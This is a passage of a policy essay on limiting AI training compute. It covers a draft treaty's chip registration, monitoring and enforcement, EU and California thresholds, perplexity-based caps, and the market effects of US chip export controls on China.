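According to the timetable in an appendix, the authorities would register the largest clusters on the first day and those above 100 chips by day 100. They would need about two years for the rest, although the treaty text allows 120 days for all clusters. Most chips are in a few very large sites, so most of the world's AI computing power would come under monitoring quickly. Finding the rest would involve far more owners and much less computing power.

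### Registering new chips

New chips are easier to follow because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, two or three companies also make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and sale until it was installed in a declared facility. Factories would have to stop making AI chips that inspectors could not track. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to keep any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

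Registration could fail if a country developed a supply chain that inspectors did not know about, and China already makes some notable AI chips of its own. Deciding which chips to include is also difficult. Scher and colleagues concede that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on the total computing power of a cluster.

They expect the monitoring of factories to have fairly small effects on other products, since today's AI chips are easy to recognise. But the draft's sales rules require authorisation to sell any "advanced" chip to a country outside the treaty, and the definition covers chips from 28-nanometre manufacturing, a process that dates from around 2011 and that manufacturers still use for cars and household electronics. Sellers could therefore need the coalition's permission to supply ordinary components to a country that refused to join, even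 if that country had no interest in training AI.

### Monitoring use

A register shows where chips are but not what they are doing. Under the draft, inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so slow cables between them can make large training runs impractical while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure electricity use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

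Some of these methods already work with cooperative operators. Ansari reports that classifiers using signs such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers have not systematically tested them on operators who try to disguise training. Power consumption alone cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation.

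A meter inside each chip would give better evidence, but there are no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. He rates twenty hardware mechanisms and concludes that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. A treaty that began soon would therefore rely heavily on inspectors inside data centres. Military and intelligence sites might get less intrusive inspections, and Scher and colleagues admit that other countries could see this as unfair.

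It is harder still to check whether a finished model is doing something dangerous, such as research that would help create a more powerful one. Scher and colleagues thought this problem manageable because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem capable of such work. Models have become much more capable since, so a treaty limited to monitoring new training would now leave out more of the danger.

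### Responding to a breach

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the member was not satisfied, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to grant access. The council could respond to a violation with closer monitoring, confiscation of hardware or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb equipment, including in countries that had never joined.

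Because intentions are hard to prove, the draft presumes that anybody who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. A careless university and a secret weapons programme would initially face the same presumption, although the draft requires any forceful response to be proportionate.

The council can order these inspections only by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, which makes the procedure weakest in a dispute between the two countries that matter most to it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well, and the draft lets a member take forceful action alone and face a review afterwards.

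### The costs that its authors admit

Scher and colleagues name several drawbacks of their plan. The world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could misuse the controls for authoritarian ends, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries more of that risk. An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rated the risk that a worldwide halt would lead to a lasting bad political order as medium, and said that a halt was not a complete strategy.

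Unlike the scientists who tested DDT on mosquitoes without looking for harm to birds, Scher and colleagues consider the side effects of their proposal. They list its drawbacks but don't say how large each might be. Their case rests on comparing these drawbacks with human extinction. If the treaty made extinction much less likely, that benefit would outweigh almost any drawback. The comparison is less useful for setting details such as the 16-chip limit, because a slightly looser limit might leave many more people unrestricted for little extra risk.

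### Reporting duties and chip registries

Governments have so far used compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers must disclose information. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not ban any training run because of its size.

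Developers may have to give notice before training starts, because they reserve compute for large runs well in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They can contest the presumption of systemic risk. To try to keep developers from avoiding the rules by compressing a large model into a small one, the Commission counts the compute that went into the original toward the smaller model's total, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the rules may cover even a model that a company keeps for its own use.

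A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide which models count as general-purpose and so have lighter duties. The European Commission first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). That threshold would have covered training runs a tenth of the size. The Commission's *General FAQ* says its guidelines are not legally binding and that each case still needs its own assessment.

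The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A unit that size can question a few dozen developers but could not monitor every data centre in Europe.

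California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires developers of models above the threshold to publish information about them and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a small company that trains a very large model is exempt from them. The federal government had its own reporting rule from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that contained it.

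Reporting duties need little surveillance because developers count and report their own computing use. They fail when a developer miscounts or doesn't report, and they cannot by themselves stop a dangerous training run. But they exempt small developers, and a government can raise or repeal a threshold without rebuilding anything, which fits Scott's advice to prefer steps that are easy to undo.

Under a chip registry, manufacturers, dealers and owners would report serial numbers and transfers, so that officials knew who was supposed to have each chip. This could help enforce export controls, because officials currently have no reliable way to check where chips go after a sale. The registry would become inaccurate as people resold, scrapped or smuggled chips. It would also miss developers who rent computing power, unless cloud companies checked their customers' identities. A customer could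 get round that check by dividing the work among several companies.

### Destroying the hardware

The most extreme form of control would destroy the chips. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gave the example of an AI system that burns all the world's graphics processors, the type of chip that includes the H100. He used it to show how drastic an action he thought would be needed to stop other people from building dangerous AI, and said he was not proposing it as a plan.

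Destroying AI chips once would not remove the need for inspectors, because the designs, the engineers and the demand for chips would remain. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the industry already replaces its stock regularly and could do so again if the factories survived. If the factories were destroyed too, Scher and colleagues think a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. By then, researchers might have found ways to train the same models with fewer chips.

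To make the effect last, somebody would have to prevent rebuilding by monitoring factories, the companies that supply their machines, the engineers who know how to use them, and anyone who tried to adapt other kinds of chip. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and ending production, and they note that even a production ban would require some monitoring of factories. They preferred to keep the chips and supervise them, because destroying them would end the useful work they do. Destruction would also be very hard to reverse if the fear behind it proved wrong.

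The table sets out what the authorities would have to identify and follow under each form of control.

| Form of control | Chips | Buildings | Firms | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a threshold (EU, California) | None directly | None directly | Developers of the largest models | Few, mainly staff who prepare reports |
| Chip registry | Every listed chip and each transfer | Declared locations | Manufacturers, dealers, owners and perhaps cloud companies | Private owners of listed chips |
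| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and all new AI chips | Data centres, chip factories and suspected hidden sites | Developers, chip companies and data-centre operators | Small owners, technicians, informers and AI researchers |
| Destruction with a ban on rebuilding | Every existing chip, then any replacement | Every site with chips, then any new factory | Chip companies and their suppliers | Engineers able to rebuild the industry and anyone hiding or adapting chips |

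## Why a limit on computing power tends to widen

A legal threshold in FLOP is fixed, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. Eventually, some training runs that lawmakers meant to stop fall below the threshold. Officials can then lower the threshold, restrict research that makes training more efficient, or let the limit lose its effect. Either of the first two options would restrict people whom the original rule didn't cover. How soon officials have to choose depends mainly on how fast training methods improve.

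### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes C FLOP to reach today, and that better methods divide this requirement by a factor g every year. After t years, it takes

C / g^t FLOP.

A threshold at T FLOP covers that ability until the requirement falls to T, which happens after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g) years.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. An ability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the ban's threshold almost at once, but it would stay in the monitored range until methods had improved a hundredfold. If methods improve by a factor of g = 3 each year, that takes about 4.2 years. It takes 2 years if g is 10, and 17.6 years if g is 1.3.

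By then a 90-day run that once needed about 260 H100 chips, costing $8 million, would need three chips costing $90,000. Officials who still wanted to prevent such a run would have to watch small businesses, university departments and some private individuals as well as data-centre companies.

### How fast methods improve

The most widely used estimate of g comes from Anson Ho and colleagues. In 2024 they compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and worked out how much less computation the later ones needed to predict text equally well. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives their result as a factor of about 3 a year.

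A newer experiment, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), suggests a slower rate. It covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and six years of better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives the combined gain, a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year.

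| Yearly improvement (g) | Where the figure comes from | Time for a requirement to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Slightly above Patel and Han's result for model design alone | 17.6 years |
| 1.9 | Patel and Han's results for data and design together | 7.2 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | A hypothetical much faster pace | 2 years |

The value of g depends on the size of the run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique saves at most a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three quarters at 10^25. The owner of a few chips may therefore gain more slowly than the rates measured at leading companies. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection,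 by contrast, helps small models most.

We can't infer much about 2026 from either estimate. In November OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

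This does not mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader indices of ability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The current value of g is therefore uncertain, and anyone designing a threshold now should allow for a value of g well above 3.

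### Research on eight chips

A limit on compute might slow the development of new methods that would weaken it, since researchers need compute to test them. To examine this possibility, Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the 36 would have fit under various caps.

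Even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, and so would a cap at the capacity of eight H100s. The draft treaty would let people keep up to sixteen H100s without inspection. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. Nine of the improvements produced the same results as older methods with less time or memory, so they could be tested without training a whole model. Those tests took almost no computation, though some needed many chips for a short time.

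Barnett's count has errors in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the large-scale tests that came later, so the real work took more compute than the estimates show. But researchers under a cap would also have used less compute, by running smaller experiments and abandoning poor ones sooner. The sample covers only pretraining and only open models.

The effect of a cap could also grow. The computation used for improvements that required a significant amount of it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continued until 2028, a typical one of these improvements would take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. A cap below that level might then slow research noticeably.

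For now, Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as laws. Scher and colleagues do this in their draft by also restricting research into training methods. That restriction covers people because of what they study, even if they own only a few chips.

### A thousand-dollar model

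*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with a leading company whose spending grows 3.57-fold each year. It assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

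They then applied a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs that relates loss to compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of training can reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers loss by less than the one before. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years, and after ten years it is less than half its peak. Under an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

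The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models available at a fixed low price were rapidly catching up with the best ones. When they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the data were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing. OpenAI's recent figures also fit their equation poorly. The equation implies that loss falls by less each year if compute grows at a steady rate, but OpenAI's loss has been falling faster.

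Two models with nearly the same loss may also differ greatly in ability. Arithmetic, for instance, makes up very little of the text a model learns from, so a model that fails at it can still predict text almost as well as one that succeeds. In a contest, even a slight advantage may decide who wins. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from their own experience instead of human text.

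The success of a compute limit, though, depends on whether small developers can reach a dangerous ability at all, even if the leaders are far ahead by then. Falling prices make that easier. At the rate the paper assumes, the three chips' worth of computing that cost $90,000 in 2025 would cost less than $25,000 four years later. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may not keep advanced abilities from becoming widespread. They suggest that governments would need either far more monitoring capacity or new targets, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

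### Routes that avoid a large training run

A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues describe a popular hypothesis that this extra compute can replace training compute one for one. If so, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference by using ten times as much compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers began using more compute per answer. Around then, developers also began using more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

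A threshold for training does not cover compute used in this way. To cover it, officials would have to monitor the data centres that answer ordinary customers' questions and identify the customers buying unusually large amounts of computation. Those customers could include a drug company or a mathematics department as well as somebody building a weapon.

Another shortcut is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Training the small model may take little compute, even if training the stronger one took a great deal. The European Commission already counts the original model's compute when a developer compresses it into a smaller one. That is harder when the developer has only collected answers from another company's service and does not know how much compute that company used. A rule against this shortcut would require AI companies to screen customers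 for suspicious patterns of questions, and developers to record where their training text came from. It would also affect people who publish collections of model outputs for research.

People who rent computing power use chips they don't own. Rules written for chips that cross a border, for example, have to change to cover a foreign customer who uses chips remotely. To close this gap, an authority makes cloud companies check who their customers are, and perhaps what those customers are running. These new duties affect thousands of businesses that have never bought an AI chip.

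Officials could decline to take any of these steps. But once people start using a route around the limit, the step that closes it has an obvious justification, because without it the original rule stops fewer of the runs it was meant to stop.

### When developers aim at the measure

French peasants responded to the tax on doors and windows by building houses with fewer of them. A limit on FLOP would similarly reward developers for finding methods that need fewer FLOP. Barnett thinks strict caps could plausibly shift research towards techniques that take little compute to discover and work well on small systems. In that case, the limit would raise g for the developers who are hardest to monitor.

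One response is to measure the model instead of the computation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this in November as OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity is the quantity whose logarithm OpenAI published. If a model gives probability p_i to the i-th of N tokens in a text that it has not seen, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

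Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so one score, log-perplexity, can track progress however developers achieve it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross one until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the present practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should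 be or when it should start.

A limit on perplexity would solve part of the problem with a FLOP limit, because it would still apply when better methods let developers reach the same perplexity with less compute. It would be less convenient for the authority, which can count chips from outside a company but needs access to a model to measure its perplexity. Small developers would also have to submit to testing once they could reach the limit.

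Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Scores for OpenAI's models support him. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the two measures can even rank models in opposite orders.

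Kaplan also objected that developers could change the score by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He proposed combining several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination would be harder to get round than a single score, but it would require companies to reveal much more, since measuring how much AI speeds up research requires looking at how the researchers work.

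In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Using 19 openly released models from January 2025 to July 2026, Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index of ability from its release date and its perplexity before later training. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds elsewhere, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies would put more effort into improvements the cap didn't restrict.

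Gaming the score is easy in principle. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data. Scores can also differ without any gaming. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the score per token, although a correction is possible. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models if the other's confidence has grown more than its accuracy.

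Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still support the proposal. They hope companies would start with an imperfect standard and improve it. But they warn of an "overhang": researchers would keep discovering better methods that the cap prevented them from using, and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, and they said so only ten days after OpenAI suggested a limit on finished models.

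### Why widening may not happen

Limits on research could work. In the example above, lowering g from 3 to 1.3 would keep the ability within the monitored range for 17.6 years instead of 4.2. That extra time is a reason to extend controls to researchers rather than to more chips, but either choice widens the controls.

Thresholds can also move up. If tests showed that models trained with 10^24 FLOP were harmless even when they used a lot of compute after training, officials could raise the draft treaty's limit and free many developers from the rules. The European Commission raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models tenfold before its guidelines took effect. Better safeguards could also lead officials to raise a limit, since a society with good defences against cyberattacks can tolerate more capable models.

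A temporary limit may end before it has to be widened. If officials set the threshold at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous ability requires, methods have to improve tenfold before the limit stops covering that ability. That takes 2.1 years at g = 3 and 3.6 years at g = 1.9, so a two-year limit would expire first. However, a threshold this low covers more harmless work from the start. Another drawback is the overhang, which could speed up progress once the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments could lift the limit gradually.

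Governments also abandon controls, as the United States did with its reporting rule for large training runs, so a compute threshold does not have to grow. But this is weak evidence about a limit that people rely on to prevent a catastrophe, because the rule only required reports and its end had nothing to do with better training methods.

The tendency to widen therefore depends on g, the margin and how long the limit lasts. To check whether it is happening, an independent team could train models just below the threshold each year with the best available methods and data, give them plenty of compute at the time of use and material from stronger models, and test them for specific dangerous abilities. If those models stayed well short of danger for several years, the case for extending the rule would be weak. It would also be weaker if the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell much more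 slowly than the compute needed to predict text, which is what most estimates of g measure. The most direct evidence against widening would be a government that kept a limit for its full term, without adding controls on research or small owners, and could show that nobody had used the gaps to build what the limit was meant to prevent.

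## What chip controls have done to markets and industries

No government has yet capped training runs, so the main real-world test of a compute chokepoint is the set of restrictions the United States has placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls cover only one country's purchases and aim to preserve an American lead, but they rely on the same scarce product that a worldwide limit would. Economists have had time to measure some of what followed.

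### Four years of rules and reversals

Until 2018 American firms could sell China a range of chips, tools and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The first big restrictions applied to particular customers. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, a telecommunications company that also designs AI chips, on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply anyone on that list, and officials usually refuse it.

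The October 2022 rule covered whole classes of goods. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists certain chips, some computers that contain them, and the equipment for making them. One aim of the rule was to weaken Chinese work on AI and supercomputing.

Because the rule defined a controlled chip by its technical characteristics, Nvidia could design weaker chips that it was still allowed to sell. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that after the Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023, Nvidia introduced the H20, which the new rule allowed, in 2024. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for the H20 too. The United States dropped that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

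In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and a January 2026 rule let officials approve sales case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to one million chips. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that the government tightened the controls again in November 2026. A Chinese company planning a data centre during these years could not know which American chips it could buy when the building was ready.

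### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identified 156 American companies whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had put on one of its restricted lists. It compared each supplier's share price around the announcement with the price that general market movements would have predicted. Prices fell 2.5 percent below the prediction, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

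After Chinese customers were listed, revenue at the companies that exported to them fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent, compared with companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to listed customers. Investment did not fall significantly. In loan records for 331 borrowers, 71 of them affected, banks cut term loans to the affected companies, charged them higher interest and shortened their repayment periods relative to the same comparison group, but did not change their credit lines.

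The suppliers also gave up Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with such customers than comparable firms did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers expected further controls, or feared liability if a permitted customer resold their goods to a forbidden one. Over three years, the suppliers did not make up for the lost Chinese customers with business in the United States or allied countries.

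These results are weaker evidence about AI chips than their precision suggests. The share-price data run from 2010 to 2022, so they mostly predate the AI chip rules, and the suppliers sold many products besides AI chips. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, added up across different years. For the yearly comparisons, the researchers left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because a later customer listing had hurt their share price more than the first. Including them made the results noisier but did not change their direction.

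Makers of AI chips may have lost less than these suppliers because demand elsewhere has been so strong. The IFP analysis examines whether making H200s for China would leave fewer chips for American customers, which would happen only if manufacturers cannot fill every order. A company with more orders than it can fill can sell the same chip to another customer. Some losses in the wider sample reached ordinary savers. In a follow-up study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds with more money in affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

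### Who took over the sales

Chinese customers adapted more quickly than their American suppliers. The New York Fed study found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already sold to them also earned more revenue.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found the same kind of replacement in trade records in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper. They compared monthly exports of controlled products to China with exports of other products and to other destinations, using 32 product categories from January 2017 to August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent, although that estimate is only weakly significant and the categories mix advanced chips with ordinary ones.

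Over the same period, other economies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose 66 percent, or about $11.45 billion, from the yearly average before the controls. Exports from the European Union rose 139 percent and those from Japan 65 percent. Some of this was probably stockpiling, since buyers could expect allied governments to add their own controls, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023. But the increase became clear only after about eight months and then persisted. China's total imports of the equipment rose, so the controls changed who sold it without reducing the supply.

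The usual figures for AI chips come from a report by market research firm IDC that Reuters reviewed. According to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), companies shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied 55 percent of them and Chinese makers nearly 41 percent. Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

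Commentators often compare Nvidia's 55 percent share in China with an earlier share of 95 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* attributes the older figure to Nvidia, so the two figures come from different counts. A count of cards is also a poor measure of computing power, because some cards do several times the work of others. The shift toward domestic chips is still fairly clear. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* describes a Bloomberg survey in which Chinese executives expected to spend 46 percent of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30 percent.

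### Chips that reached China anyway

Chinese buyers also obtained large numbers of controlled chips illegally. The April 2026 Epoch AI report estimated the total from court documents, press investigations and assumptions about how much goes undetected. Its median estimate is that the chips obtained through the end of 2025 together had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all AI computing power in China. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

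Other estimates are just as uncertain. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, which would be on the high side. McGuire notes that congressional hearings in December 2026 did not establish the number.

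Even Epoch AI's careful public estimate does not narrow the number of chips that reached prohibited destinations to within a factor of five, which is evidence that the chip trade has limited legibility in Scott's sense.

### Evidence that the controls bind

Replacement and smuggling have not given Chinese companies all the computing power they want. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

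They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The resulting estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Comparing single sites could mislead if China spread its chips over more places. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, over 40 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. But these totals include data centres without AI chips, so they mainly suggest that China has enough buildings and electricity. It is short of chips, and Epoch AI traces that shortage largely to the special memory that Huawei needs for them.

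The Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows how far Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones and where they still fall short. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026) cites people who say the company also plans to install at least 160,000 newer Ascend chips there.

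Running a finished model demands less of a chip than training a new one. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model. In October 2026, Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek still could not buy the computing power it needed, though they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. So far the controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers but have not kept them from building competitive models.

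### Would China have built the industry anyway?

China's leaders saw their dependence on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. The Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70 percent domestic chips by 2025. A national investment fund put about $20 billion into the industry, and another $28 billion from 2019. During 2023 China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points. Bonnet and colleagues link that rise to factories planned under these programmes. New factories take years to build, so the October 2022 export controls could not have caused much of the rise.

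Other sectors support this reading. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Chinese solar panel and electric car companies rose without comparable controls to push them, although it does not claim that controls would have stopped them. China also expanded in older types of chip, which the controls largely left alone. Its capacity in them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

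The opposing view is that the controls gave the new industry its customers. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that Chinese AI companies had preferred American chips, and that the controls helped convince them and their government that they had to become self-sufficient. It adds that Huawei executives have openly acknowledged American policy's role. If Nvidia's 95 percent figure is even roughly right, years of subsidies had done little to change the preference for American chips.

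The New York Fed study comes closest to a direct test. Chinese companies on American export control lists took on more new Chinese suppliers than unlisted Chinese companies did in the same years. Both groups operated under the same industrial policy, so the listing probably caused the difference. Extra help from the Chinese government to the listed companies could also explain it, since the government supported Huawei directly.

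Industrial policy seems to account for most of China's chip factories, while the controls shifted demand to them from customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. That shift matters most for AI chips, and it has been hard to reverse. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in 2025, the Chinese government kept it out.

### What a worldwide cap on training would add

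Under the present controls, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China can go to a buyer in Texas. If every country capped training, no foreign buyer could replace the lost demand for very large training runs. Chip owners would not lose everything, because the chips could still run finished models, but they have built many of their data centers expecting larger models.

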